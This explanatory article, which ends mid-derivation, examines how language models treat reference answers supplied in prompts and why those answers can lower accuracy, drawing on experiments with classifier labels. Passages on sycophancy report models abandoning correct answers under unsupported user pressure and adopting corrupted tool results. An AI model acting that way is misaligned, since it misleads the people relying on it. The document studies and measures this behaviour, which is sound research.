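# Do language models use the answers and reasons supplied in a prompt, and why can supplying them lower accuracy?

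## What is supplied, and how its effect is measured

A language model responds to a prompt, which is text that a person or another program gives it. The prompt often contains both a question and an answer to it, such as the output of a trained classifier, a doctor's opinion or the entry in an answer key. People add these answers because they expect the model to do better with them. The model may repeat the supplied answer, ignore it or contradict it, and in some experiments it scores lower with the answer than without it.

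Take a prompt about a film review:

> Is the following film review positive or negative?
>
> Review: "The first hour drags, but I would happily sit through it again."
>
> A sentiment classifier labelled this review: negative.
>
> The classifier is sometimes wrong.
>
> Reason for the label: the reviewer complains about the pacing.

A classifier is a program, usually much smaller than a language model, that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into fixed categories. Its label here, "negative", is the *reference answer*, which is an answer to the question being asked that the prompt supplies for the model to use. A reference answer may be right or wrong, and this one is wrong because the reviewer would gladly see the film again. The classifier is the *source*, but a source can also be a person, another language model or an answer key. The sentence about the classifier's mistakes is a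 *caveat*. A statement that the classifier is right on 90% of reviews would also be a caveat. The final line is a *rationale*, which is reasoning that supports the reference answer.

Published studies have used similar prompts. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, attached a classifier's label and confidence to each item, including sentences from film reviews. Most classifiers don't output reasons, so a person or another model has to write the rationale, and either can write one for a wrong label. Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, had a language model write a short explanation for every option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones.

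*Few-shot examples* are solved examples placed before the real question. A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. A *hint* is a reference answer that experimenters insert to see whether the model's answer changes. An *override* occurs when the model's final answer differs from the reference answer. The *follow rate* is the share of cases in which the model gives the reference answer, though the exact definition varies between studies.

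### Sycophancy and knowledge conflict

Following a reference answer overlaps with *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat a model's deference to a user's false belief as one case of a broader tendency to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains. They added a claim in favour of a wrong option to exam questions that four recent models had answered correctly. The models changed their answers more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a suggestion can carry evidence, in which case switching answers may be a rational update.

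The other related subject is *knowledge conflict*, in which the prompt contradicts the model's *stored knowledge*, or what it learned in training. Results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept the stored answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped the names in a passage, with a later one in which models followed a fluent contradicting passage 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Such studies first have to establish which answers the model has stored. *Task Matters* (2025), for instance, counts a belief as stored only if the model gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt. Reference answers don't always create a conflict. Many agree with what the model would have answered anyway, and a newly written film review has no stored answer to contradict.

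### Two baselines

"Lower accuracy" can mean lower than the model alone or lower than the source alone. The model's *no-hint accuracy* is its score on the questions when the prompt contains no reference answer. *Source accuracy* is the share of questions on which the reference answer is right, which is also the score anyone could get by copying the source. A result can easily be above one of these accuracies and below the other, and many papers compare it with only one.

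Research on people who work with AI has the same problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, call it augmentation when a person with an AI system beats the person alone, and synergy when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Their automated review gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, the pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI system alone, and in those, the pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The other 1,784 can show that the AI helped the person, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

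Language models can show much the same pattern. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), a study of loan defaults, adding a classifier's output to the prompt raised the model's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks risky borrowers above safe ones) from 0.719 to 0.782, but the classifier alone reached 0.790.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports a test in which seven current models read numerical summaries of 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant and chose one of six diagnoses, first unaided and then with a specialist classifier's prediction. Their average accuracy was 64.67% unaided and 77.43% with the prediction, while the classifier alone scored 83.33%. The prediction therefore raised the models' accuracy by 12.8 points, but an engineer who already had the classifier would have lost 5.9 points by passing its output through a language model. Kim required a classifier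 that erred and disagreed with the models often enough to study, so the size of this gap may be different with other classifiers.

In many hint experiments only the no-hint comparison makes sense, because the experimenters decide how often the hint is right.

### The accuracy identity

Let s be the source accuracy, c the model's accuracy on questions where the reference answer is right, and w its accuracy where the reference answer is wrong. Every question belongs to one of these two groups, so

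accuracy with the reference = s·c + (1 − s)·w

Kawada and Kellis (2026) use this formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* to work out when consulting a source improves accuracy. The formula follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any model and any source.

Suppose a model classifies 84% of film reviews correctly on its own, and the classifier behind the reference answers is right on 70%. With the label in the prompt, the model is right on 95% of the reviews that the classifier gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong. Then

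0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.665 + 0.150 = 0.815

The result, 81.5%, is a loss of 2.5 points against the model alone, although the model corrects half of the classifier's errors. Now swap in a classifier that is right 90% of the time and leave the model's behaviour as it was. The sum becomes 0.855 + 0.050 = 0.905, and 90.5% beats both the model's 84% and, narrowly, the classifier's 90%. Other source accuracies give the following, with c and w fixed:

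| Source accuracy | Accuracy with the reference | Against the model alone (84%) | Against the source alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 81.5% | −2.5 | +11.5 |
| 80% | 86.0% | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +6.5 | +0.5 |
| 95% | 92.75% | +8.75 | −2.25 |

If g is the no-hint accuracy and c is larger than w, the reference answer improves on the model alone when s exceeds (g − w)/(c − w), a threshold that Kawada and Kellis derive. In the example, this threshold is 0.34/0.45, or about 76%. The combination is more accurate than the source when (1 − s)·w is larger than s·(1 − c), which in the example means a source accuracy below about 91%. The combination therefore beats both the model alone and the source only when the source's accuracy is between about 76% and 91%.

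A wrong reference answer can lower accuracy more when the model is stronger. Kawada and Kellis gave open-weight models arithmetic problems together with wrong answers close to the true ones. On problems that were almost never solved unaided, such an answer raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably by narrowing the search. When unaided accuracy was 76.3%, the same kind of wrong answer cut it to 22.4%. They also found that even a correct reference answer lowered accuracy under some conditions, so c can fall below g.

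The step from a 70% classifier to a 90% one assumed that c and w stay the same. Kawada and Kellis call this the fixed-policy assumption, and it can fail. If the prompt mentions how accurate the source is, the model may follow a better source more readily. The new source may also make different mistakes. One model they tested, Gemma-4-31B, accepted its own most frequent wrong answer in 65.4% of trials and comparable wrong values in 6.4%. Two sources with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different values of w, depending on whether their errors are ones the model already tended to make.

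### Two routes to a loss

The lost points can come from accepting wrong answers or from rejecting right ones. To separate these, split the no-hint accuracy by the same two groups of questions: g₁ where the reference answer is right, g₀ where it is wrong. Then

change against the model alone = s·(c − g₁) + (1 − s)·(w − g₀)

change against the source alone = (1 − s)·w − s·(1 − c)

Suppose the 70% classifier labels 1,000 reviews, 700 of them correctly, and the model alone scores 84% on both the correctly and the wrongly labeled reviews. With the labels, the model's accuracy rises to 95% on the 700 correctly labeled reviews, so it gets 77 more right. On the 300 wrongly labeled reviews, its accuracy falls to 50%, so it gets 102 fewer right. The net loss of 25 comes entirely from wrong labels that the model accepted. If the model rejects a right label on a review it would have gotten wrong alone,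 it misses a possible gain but does not lower its accuracy in this comparison.

Measured against the source's own accuracy, that same rejection is a loss. With the 95% classifier, the model rejects about 48 of 950 right labels and corrects 25 of 50 wrong ones, so it ends up less accurate than the classifier. A more accurate source leaves the model fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject. Research on human decisions calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026).

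Kim counted both across 1,050 answers, one from each of seven models for each of 150 runs. The classifier was right in 875 cases, and the models given its prediction were right in 726 of those, so c is 83.0%. The classifier was wrong in the other 175, and the models were right in 87 of those, so w is 49.7%. With s at 83.3%, the identity gives the observed accuracy of 77.43%. The models were less accurate than the classifier mostly because they rejected correct predictions. In 295 cases only the classifier had been right, and the models given its prediction were still wrong in 140 of them. In 99 cases only the unaided model had been right, and adding the prediction led to a wrong answer in 15 of them.

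The pooled counts combine opposite failures. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 96.6% of the available corrections but kept only 25% of its own right answers when given a wrong prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers but accepted none of the corrections. Kim also tried an instruction to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either. With this instruction, lost right answers fell from 15 to 6, missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 76.1%.

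An average follow rate can't show any of this. In a task with two labels, let A be the share of all cases in which the model accepts a wrong reference answer and R the share in which it rejects a right one. Then

follow rate = s + A − R

accuracy = 1 − A − R

A model can err by following a wrong label or by rejecting a right one. The follow rate determines only the difference between these two error counts, while accuracy depends on their sum. For example, two models might each follow the 70% accurate classifier on 800 of 1,000 reviews. If one follows all 700 right labels and 100 wrong ones, it scores 90%. If the other follows 560 right labels and 240 wrong ones, it scores 62%. The follow rate is even less informative when there are more than two options, because a model can reject a wrong reference answer and then pick another wrong one.

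Published measures differ in how many effects they combine. Anagnostidis and Bulian recommend every option in turn and define influence as how often a model picks the recommended one. This includes cases where the model would have picked that option anyway, and on a four-option question three of the four recommendations are wrong. They also report right and wrong recommendations separately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which counts only people who change their initial answer to adopt the advice, but it also combines good and bad changes.

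Sycophancy scores have the same weakness. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark in which users dispute a model's answers, found sycophancy in about 58% of cases. *PARROT* (2025) reports that most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) puts changes from right to wrong at 14.7% of cases. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses only the right-to-wrong rate, on the ground that a change in the other direction is not clearly an error. That is reasonable for a study of sycophancy, but a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

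Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, report how often a model gives up a right answer when someone disagrees without giving evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure lowered the first rate by 32.9 percentage points and the second by 53.7. Shapira and colleagues see a similar link across models that were not specifically trained to resist pressure. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5, in a test where half of the suggestions were correct.

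Even separate rates need a control, because models sometimes change an answer when given nothing new. Kim measured this by sending each unaided prompt twice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replays a conversation with only the user's objection deleted, then subtracts the changes that still occur. This subtraction can change how a result is interpreted. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) showed models their own earlier wrong answer again, followed by a short note with the correct one. They ended on the correct answer in 23.3% of cases when they were shown their full reasoning and in 43.9% when they were shown only the conclusion. Without the note, the figures were 8.5% and 29.6%. The note therefore added 14.8 and 14.3 points, so the gap between the first two figures is not evidence that the reasoning made models much less receptive to the note.

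## Adding a trained classifier's prediction to the prompt

A classifier can learn from thousands of labelled examples, far more than people usually put in a prompt. Some of what it learns is how the annotators applied the labels, for instance whether they called a plain statement of fact in a review "neutral". Current language models can still lack this knowledge. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) ran Jev, a model that answers from a prompt and reports a confidence, on tasks from 24 published papers. Jev scored below the papers' own methods on six of 13 test sets. The study then tested how much training labels would help, using eight tasks chosen because they had large gaps due to annotation conventions.

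Putting the classifier's label in the prompt is an easy way to pass this knowledge on. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiments still show which parts of the prompt made a difference, and some of the same failures appear in later work.

### SuperICL

Xu and colleagues called their 2023 method SuperICL, for "super in-context learning". It starts with *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The steps are:

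1. Fine-tune a small model, such as RoBERTa-large, on the whole training set.
2. Draw some examples at random from the same training set (32 in the main experiment) and run the small model on each.
3. Write each example into the prompt with the small model's label, its confidence and the true label.
4. Add the test item with the small model's label and confidence, and let the large model fill in the final label.
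5. If the final label differs from the small model's, optionally ask the large model to explain why.

The task in one test item was to decide whether two sentences were equivalent. In one, Muhammad was to be a witness at a hearing for Malvo, and in the other, Malvo was to be a witness at a hearing for Muhammad. RoBERTa labelled them equivalent with a confidence of 0.82. GPT-3.5 correctly overrode the label, and its explanation was that the sentences were about different people.

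On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the published averages are 81.32 for GPT-3.5 with solved examples only, 88.68 for RoBERTa and 89.90 for the combination. These averages don't match the individual task scores; the combination's eight scores, for example, have a mean of 87.5. The individual scores are probably more reliable, and most of them show a small gain over RoBERTa. The gain was 2.9 points on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are equivalent, and between 0.02 and 0.63 points on four other tasks and both test sets of MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

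Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. The table below includes SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Prompt or model | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, solved examples only | 80.80 | 91.39 | 60.05 |
| RoBERTa alone | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |
| GPT-3.5 with the label only | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |
| Label and confidence | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
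| Label and solved examples | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| Label, confidence and solved examples | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
| Same, but no label on the test item | 81.23 | 92.43 | 65.69 |

When given only RoBERTa's predicted label, without any solved examples, GPT-3.5 performed as well as RoBERTa or slightly better. On MRPC, it clearly outperformed RoBERTa only when the prompt included both RoBERTa's confidence and solved examples. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 overrode RoBERTa's labels on MRPC mostly when RoBERTa's confidence was low, which suggests that it was using the confidence figure.

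The GPT-3.5 baseline of 60.05 on MRPC is unusually low. With four other random draws of examples, GPT-3.5 scored between 65.44 and 73.53. The combination of GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa varied less, from 84.31 to 87.99 across the five draws, and beat RoBERTa alone every time.

#### Overrides

GPT-3.5 overrode 0.22% of RoBERTa's labels on MNLI, 0.23% on SST-2 and 12.5% on MRPC. On MRPC, 64.71% of the overrides were right. MRPC has only two labels, so a right override always fixes an error and a wrong one always spoils a correct label. The gain over RoBERTa should therefore be

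12.5% × (64.71% − 35.29%) = 3.7 points

but the main results show 2.9. Different runs may explain this, since the choice of examples alone moved the combined score by as much as 3.7 points. The MNLI figures have a similar problem. Overriding 0.22% of labels cannot raise accuracy by 0.63 points, the gain on one of the two MNLI test sets, though it fits the 0.14-point gain on the other.

On most of these tasks, then, GPT-3.5 nearly always repeated RoBERTa's answer. The published gains over GPT-3.5 alone are real, but combining the two models improved little on RoBERTa alone.

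#### Two failures

Xu and colleagues also tested 15 languages, using XLM-V, a multilingual classifier trained on the task in English. GPT-3.5 with the classifier's predictions in its prompt scored higher than the classifier alone in every language but Urdu. There, GPT-3.5 alone scored 51.18, the classifier 63.57 and the combination 57.90. The 5.7-point drop from the classifier's score means that GPT-3.5 must have replaced correct labels with wrong ones on at least 5.7% of the items. Xu and colleagues point to GPT-3.5's poor Urdu. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-3.5 was also weak in Swahili (56.13), where the combination still beat the classifier by 1.5 points.

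Adding the classifier's label can also lower the large model's accuracy. On ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool language models, GPT-3.5 scored 54.69 on its own and 47.44 with RoBERTa's labels in the prompt. RoBERTa itself scored 30.78, which is worse than guessing among three options. The solved examples in the prompt may have made the drop larger. They came from MNLI, the dataset RoBERTa was trained on, so its labels on them were probably almost all correct and made it look more reliable than it was on ANLI.

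### SuperContext and the stated confidence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners*, tested a similar prompt, SuperContext, on data that differed from the classifier's training data. For instance, they trained their classifier, ELECTRA-large, to identify sentiment in film reviews, then used it to label reviews from Amazon and Yelp. They gave ChatGPT the classifier's label and confidence, and told it to use the prediction "as a reference to aid your judgment".

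The averages below cover 15 test datasets for eight tasks. The QNLI task is to decide whether a passage answers a question, and the STS-B task is to rate how similar two sentences are.

| | MNLI | QNLI | STS-B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELECTRA alone | 87.30 | 82.66 | 80.74 | 79.86 |
| ChatGPT alone | 41.54 | 81.82 | 72.61 | 66.67 |
| ChatGPT with the label | 77.21 | 82.66 | 80.74 | 78.43 |
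| ChatGPT with label and confidence | 87.24 | 82.91 | 78.75 | 80.05 |
| ChatGPT, also explaining itself | 80.73 | 83.81 | 76.15 | 78.77 |

When the prompt also showed ELECTRA's confidence, ChatGPT beat ELECTRA by only 0.19 points on average. It overrode 3.02% of ELECTRA's labels, and 57.88% of those overrides were right. On QNLI, it overrode 15.11% of the labels, and 50.81% of those overrides were right, which is close to chance because QNLI has two possible answers.

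When the prompt left out ELECTRA's confidence, ChatGPT's scores matched ELECTRA's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks, as they would if it copied every label. But on MNLI it scored 77.21, ten points below ELECTRA, so it must have rejected many correct labels. Yang and colleagues don't explain why leaving out the confidence would make ChatGPT copy the labels on seven tasks but reject many correct ones on the eighth.

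Including the classifier's confidence may have lowered the score of Llama 2, a smaller open-weight model, on STS-B. Llama 2 scored 37.12 alone and 45.67 with the label and confidence but no solved examples. Without the confidence, it scored 80.74, the same as ELECTRA. The difference could instead come from the solved examples, because a version with both the confidence and 16 examples also scored 80.74, and Yang and colleagues do not specify whether the version without the confidence included examples. On MNLI, Llama 2 scored higher with the confidence (85.45) than without it (76.68).

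Yang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to rate from 0 to 1 how much the classifier's prediction influenced it, and to name the words that mattered most. Its average score fell from 80.05 to 78.77, with the largest drop on MNLI. They suggest that the extra request overloaded the model. The request may also have led ChatGPT to override good labels from the classifier more often, and its own judgment was poor on MNLI, but they did not count overrides separately for this condition.

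A final test used SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. When the prompt included a small model's proposed answer, ChatGPT's accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 32.35% to 54.65%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79.35% to 60.71%, so the overall score rose by less than two points. Part of the drop on answerable questions could be a formatting problem, because the share of responses in the required format also fell, from 96.97% to 85.18%.

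### Several classifiers at once

If a large model mostly copies one classifier's label, labels that disagree might force it to choose between them. In *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles*, Mojarradi, McCraith and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B the labels and confidences of two to five classifiers. The combination beat a majority vote of the classifiers on SST-2, MRPC and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical). On MNLI, the vote scored slightly higher, at 91.39 against 91.27 for the best combination.

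Mojarradi and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments and reported the best combination for each number of classifiers, so some of the smaller gains may come from picking the highest score. Llama 3 reached 87.45 on MNLI with one classifier's prediction in the prompt, but every classifier they tested on that task scored at least 88.68 by itself.

Weak classifiers sometimes helped. A classifier that is poor overall can still be right on items that the language model gets wrong. On CoLA, two classifiers scored 52.78 and 53.51 and Llama 3 alone scored 55.43, but Llama 3 with both classifiers' labels scored as much as 62.21. Another test was to identify which of 21 subjects a medical exam question belonged to. A classifier with only 29.86% accuracy raised Llama 3's accuracy from 79.43% to as much as 82.00%, though it helped in only three of five settings.

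The model benefits from such a source only if it gives the source's label the right weight, and the solved examples can help by showing when the classifiers were right or wrong. In the medical test, the best combination reached 84.29% accuracy when each solved example included the classifiers' labels and confidences. When Mojarradi and colleagues removed these from the examples but kept them on the test question, accuracy dropped to 78.86%, slightly below that of Llama 3 without any classifier.

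### Sentiment labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini

Neither SuperICL nor SuperContext fine-tuned the large model. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, Beno (2025) compared fine-tuned and ordinary versions of the same models and found that adding the classifier's label to the prompt had opposite effects on the two versions.

The task was to classify reviews as negative, neutral or positive. Beno merged film reviews from SST-3 with business reviews from the two rounds of a dataset called DynaSent, which gave 102,097 training examples and 6,530 test examples. The classifiers were two sizes of ELECTRA, Base and Large, and the language models were GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The prompt introduced the label in a field with this description:

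> The sentiment classification proposed by a model fine-tuned on sentiment.

The description contained no caveat, accuracy figure or instructions for using the label, and the basic version also left out the classifier's confidence. But it suggested expertise by presenting the classifier as a specialist in this specific task.

The scores below are macro F1, averaged over two runs. F1 for a label combines precision, the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of reviews with that true label that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels. The label in the prompt is always ELECTRA Base's prediction.

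| | All reviews | DynaSent R1 | DynaSent R2 | SST-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELECTRA Base alone | 79.14 | 82.12 | 70.67 | 69.04 |
| 4o-mini alone | 79.41 | 81.16 | 77.02 | 69.99 |
| 4o-mini with the label | 82.50 | 86.40 | 75.33 | 70.88 |
| Fine-tuned 4o-mini alone | 86.70 | 89.65 | 87.00 | 75.83 |
| Fine-tuned 4o-mini with the label | 81.06 | 84.67 | 73.06 | 69.70 |
| 4o-mini trained with the label | 81.84 | 85.20 | 77.29 | 70.70 |
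| Same, five passes through the data | 83.67 | 86.38 | 81.19 | 75.02 |
| Trained without the label, five passes | 84.86 | 87.74 | 86.22 | 75.38 |

#### Without fine-tuning

ELECTRA Base and the ordinary 4o-mini scored about the same alone, and together they scored about three points higher than either. GPT-4o scored 79.97 alone and 83.19 with ELECTRA Large's label in its prompt, compared with 82.76 for the classifier alone.

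In the first run, 4o-mini changed its answer to match ELECTRA Base's label on 960 reviews. The new answer was right 548 times and wrong 412 times, which Beno counts as a net gain of 136. That probably understates the benefit, because with three labels a model can switch from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy in that run rose from 80.34% to 83.35%, or about 197 more reviews classified correctly. GPT-4o's new answers were right 521 times and wrong 481 times, a net gain of only 40 by the same count, yet it classified about 192 more reviews correctly.

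Despite the overall gain, ELECTRA Base's label lowered 4o-mini's score on DynaSent R2, the harder set of business reviews, from 77.02 to 75.33. ELECTRA Base itself scored more than six points below 4o-mini on that set. The evidence for this loss is weak because the R2 test set has only 720 reviews. Measured by accuracy, 4o-mini gave 10 fewer correct answers with the label in one run and 18 fewer in the other.

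On R2, a classifier weaker than the language model could still raise its score. GPT-4o scored 80.14 alone and ELECTRA Large scored 77.33, but GPT-4o given ELECTRA's label scored 82.06. When Beno replaced the label with the classifier's probabilities for the three sentiments, GPT-4o fell to 78.42, below its score without help, while 4o-mini rose slightly, from 78.73 to 79.41. Over the whole test set, neither probabilities nor similar solved examples improved much on the label alone.

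#### With fine-tuning

Fine-tuning alone raised 4o-mini's score from 79.41 to 86.70. Adding ELECTRA Base's label to the prompt then lowered it by 5.6 points, to 81.06, and by almost 14 points on R2. Given this label, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the ordinary model.

Beno next tried fine-tuning with the label in the training prompts, so that the model could learn when to rely on it. After one pass through the data, the score recovered by less than one point, to 81.84. After five passes, it was 83.67.

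Beno also reports the follow rate, here the share of reviews on which the model's answer matched ELECTRA's label. It fell from 96.34% after one pass to 89.66% after five, while the gap between the follow rates for right and wrong labels grew from 16.89 to 35.95 points. Beno's classifiers were right on 80 to 83% of reviews, which is enough to calculate the two rates separately. After one pass, the model followed more than 99% of right labels and about 83% of wrong ones. After five, it followed about 96 or 97% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones.

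With longer training, the model learned to catch more of the classifier's errors but also rejected a few more correct labels. The model trained for five passes with the label still scored three points below the model trained for one pass without it.

That comparison slightly overstates the label's harm, because five passes of training lowered the score from 86.70 to 84.86 even without a label. Compared with 84.86, the score after five passes was 1.2 points lower with ELECTRA Base's label and almost the same, at 84.83, with ELECTRA Large's. The extra training had essentially removed the damage from ELECTRA Large's label, but the label still didn't improve the score.

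### Why the label hurt the fine-tuned models

#### A weaker classifier

After fine-tuning, the language models were better than the classifiers, so a model that copied its classifier would lose accuracy. The sizes of the losses are consistent with copying. ELECTRA Base scored 7.6 points lower than the fine-tuned 4o-mini, and adding its label to the prompt lowered 4o-mini's score by 5.6 points. ELECTRA Large scored 3.9 points lower than 4o-mini, and its label lowered 4o-mini's score by 2.8 points. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 4.0 points higher than ELECTRA Large, and the label lowered its score by 2.8 points too. In each case, the language model's score fell roughly 70% of the way to the classifier's.

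A weak classifier lowers accuracy only if the model accepts too many of its errors. GPT-4o's accuracy on R2 rose with predictions from a classifier less accurate than itself, and Llama 3's accuracy on the medical questions rose with predictions from one that was usually wrong. The classifier's weakness explains how much accuracy the fine-tuned models could lose by copying its predictions, but not why they copied so many of them.

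#### A mismatch between training and test prompts

Beno first suspected the prompt format. The models had been fine-tuned on prompts without a field for a classifier's decision, and Beno had noticed that even slight changes from the training prompt lowered their scores. Training with the label in the prompt removes this mismatch. It recovered 0.8 of the 5.6 points lost with ELECTRA Base's label. With ELECTRA Large's label, it recovered 0.2 points for 4o-mini and 0.3 for GPT-4o.

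The mismatch therefore seems to be a small part of the problem on average, although the recovery was larger on R2, from 73.06 to 77.29. A cleaner test, which Beno did not run, would put an irrelevant field of the same length in the fine-tuned model's prompt. If accuracy still fell by several points, the format would be the cause.

#### Overlapping knowledge

ELECTRA and the fine-tuned GPT models learned from the same 102,097 reviews. 4o-mini without fine-tuning could pick up the annotators' conventions from ELECTRA's label, but the fine-tuned version had already learned them. This would explain why the label didn't help the fine-tuned model, but not why it lowered the score, since a model can ignore redundant information.

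Models can also share errors when their training data doesn't overlap so obviously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with language models that grade answers. The language models repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors, about twice as often as expected if the errors were independent. The study then simulated systems in which Jev grades the cases it is confident about and a language model grades the rest. Even with ideally chosen confidence thresholds, none of these systems beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points. The language models did not see Jev's answers, so the shared errors limit what any combination of the two could gain, whether or not Jev's label goes in a prompt.

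#### Labels that were too good in training

Another possible cause, which Beno does not discuss, is that ELECTRA labelled the same reviews it had been trained on. Classifiers are usually more accurate on their training data than on new data. If that happened here, ELECTRA's labels were nearly all correct during fine-tuning, so the language model learned to copy them, but 20% were wrong in the test. The 2023 SuperICL prompts have the same weakness because they draw their solved examples from the classifier's training set.

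Beno's training records fit this account. When GPT-4o was trained on the full prompt without the label, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.1150 on the training data and 0.1056 on separate validation data. With the label, the training loss fell to 0.1075 and the validation loss rose to 0.1242. 4o-mini showed the same pattern. One would expect this pattern if the label was more reliable on the training data than on the validation data. That difference in reliability is an inference, however, because Beno does not report ELECTRA's accuracy on its training data.

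The usual remedy is to split the training data and label each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that the language model learns from realistic errors. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, control the errors more directly. They present each problem with no added information, with a misleading signal, with a correct signal and with an irrelevant one, then train on preferred and rejected answers balanced across the four versions. On open models, this substantially reduced how often a misleading signal turned a right answer wrong, and accuracy held up in the other three conditions. Training on misleading signals alone could produce a model that ignores all signals.

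Beno suggests that fine-tuning weakens the critical thinking a chat model would otherwise apply to the label. The experiment does not test this directly, and the five-pass result counts somewhat against it, because more fine-tuning with the label made the model more selective.

### Tests with current models

In Kim's test on the simulated chemical plant, models without fine-tuning for the task rejected too many of the classifier's correct labels, the opposite of the problem Beno found. Always choosing the correct answer when either the unaided model or the classifier had it would have given 92.76% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for the classifier alone, so shared errors were not the main obstacle.

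Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers when the classifier was wrong, but accepted none of the classifier's corrections to its wrong answers. It scored 83.3% with or without the prediction. The classifier also scored 83.3% but failed on different cases, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 93.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3 also kept all of their right answers when the classifier was wrong, and accepted 36%, 19% and 52% of the possible corrections, respectively. These rates rest on small numbers, since the classifier was wrong on at most 15 of the cases that any model got right on its own.

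Kim's prompt may have encouraged this caution by calling the prediction a "case-specific prior" and adding that it was "not itself physical evidence", whereas Beno's field described a specialist model. The two experiments also differ in task, models and data, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the wording.

When Kim replaced the classifier with another of similar accuracy (84.0%), the models scored 5.7 points below it. Showing each model its own earlier diagnosis next to the classifier's, and telling it to weigh the two, lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 72.2%. The models no longer changed any right answers to wrong ones, but they failed to make 215 of 295 possible corrections. Since the earlier diagnosis always came immediately before the request to decide, the models may have been responding to its position.

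When Kim raised the reasoning setting for four of the models, their accuracy rose by 5.2 points without the classifier's prediction and by 2.2 points with it. They still missed about half of the available corrections.

Better evidence about the case did make models less likely to abandon a right answer. In a separate experiment on faulty bearings, Kim gave the models a wrong diagnosis, supposedly from an engineer. When the models had a generic summary of the vibration data, the wrong diagnosis led them to abandon 34.1% of their right answers on average, after subtracting changes that also occurred when Kim repeated the question. When they had measurements that pointed to specific faults, the figure was 9.5%. Kim compared only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from both descriptions, so the difference isn't simply due to easier questions.

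Tests on the bearing data also used labels from real classifiers that had not been trained on the bearing being classified. Of the 22 comparisons with enough classifier errors to be informative, only one showed a gain over the better single source that was clearly distinguishable from chance. Three showed a clear loss, and 18 were inconclusive.

Other current systems accept wrong information far too often. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results that 14 models received from web searches, code execution and other language models. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. In some cases they adopted it despite questioning it in their reasoning or even stating the right answer. These rates measure only how often models accept wrong information,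 so Kim's models, which accepted few wrong labels, would have scored fairly well.

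## Warnings and stated accuracy: how much weight a supplied answer gets

A reference answer should get more weight when its source is more accurate and when the model's confidence in its own answer is lower. If a question has two possible answers and the model and the source err independently, probability theory gives an exact rule for combining the model's answer with the reference answer.

The rule uses log-odds. If an answer has probability p of being right, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. If the model is sure of its answer with probability p and the source has accuracy s, then

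new log-odds of the model's answer = ln(p/(1 − p)) ± ln(s/(1 − s))

with a plus sign if the source agrees and a minus sign if it disagrees.

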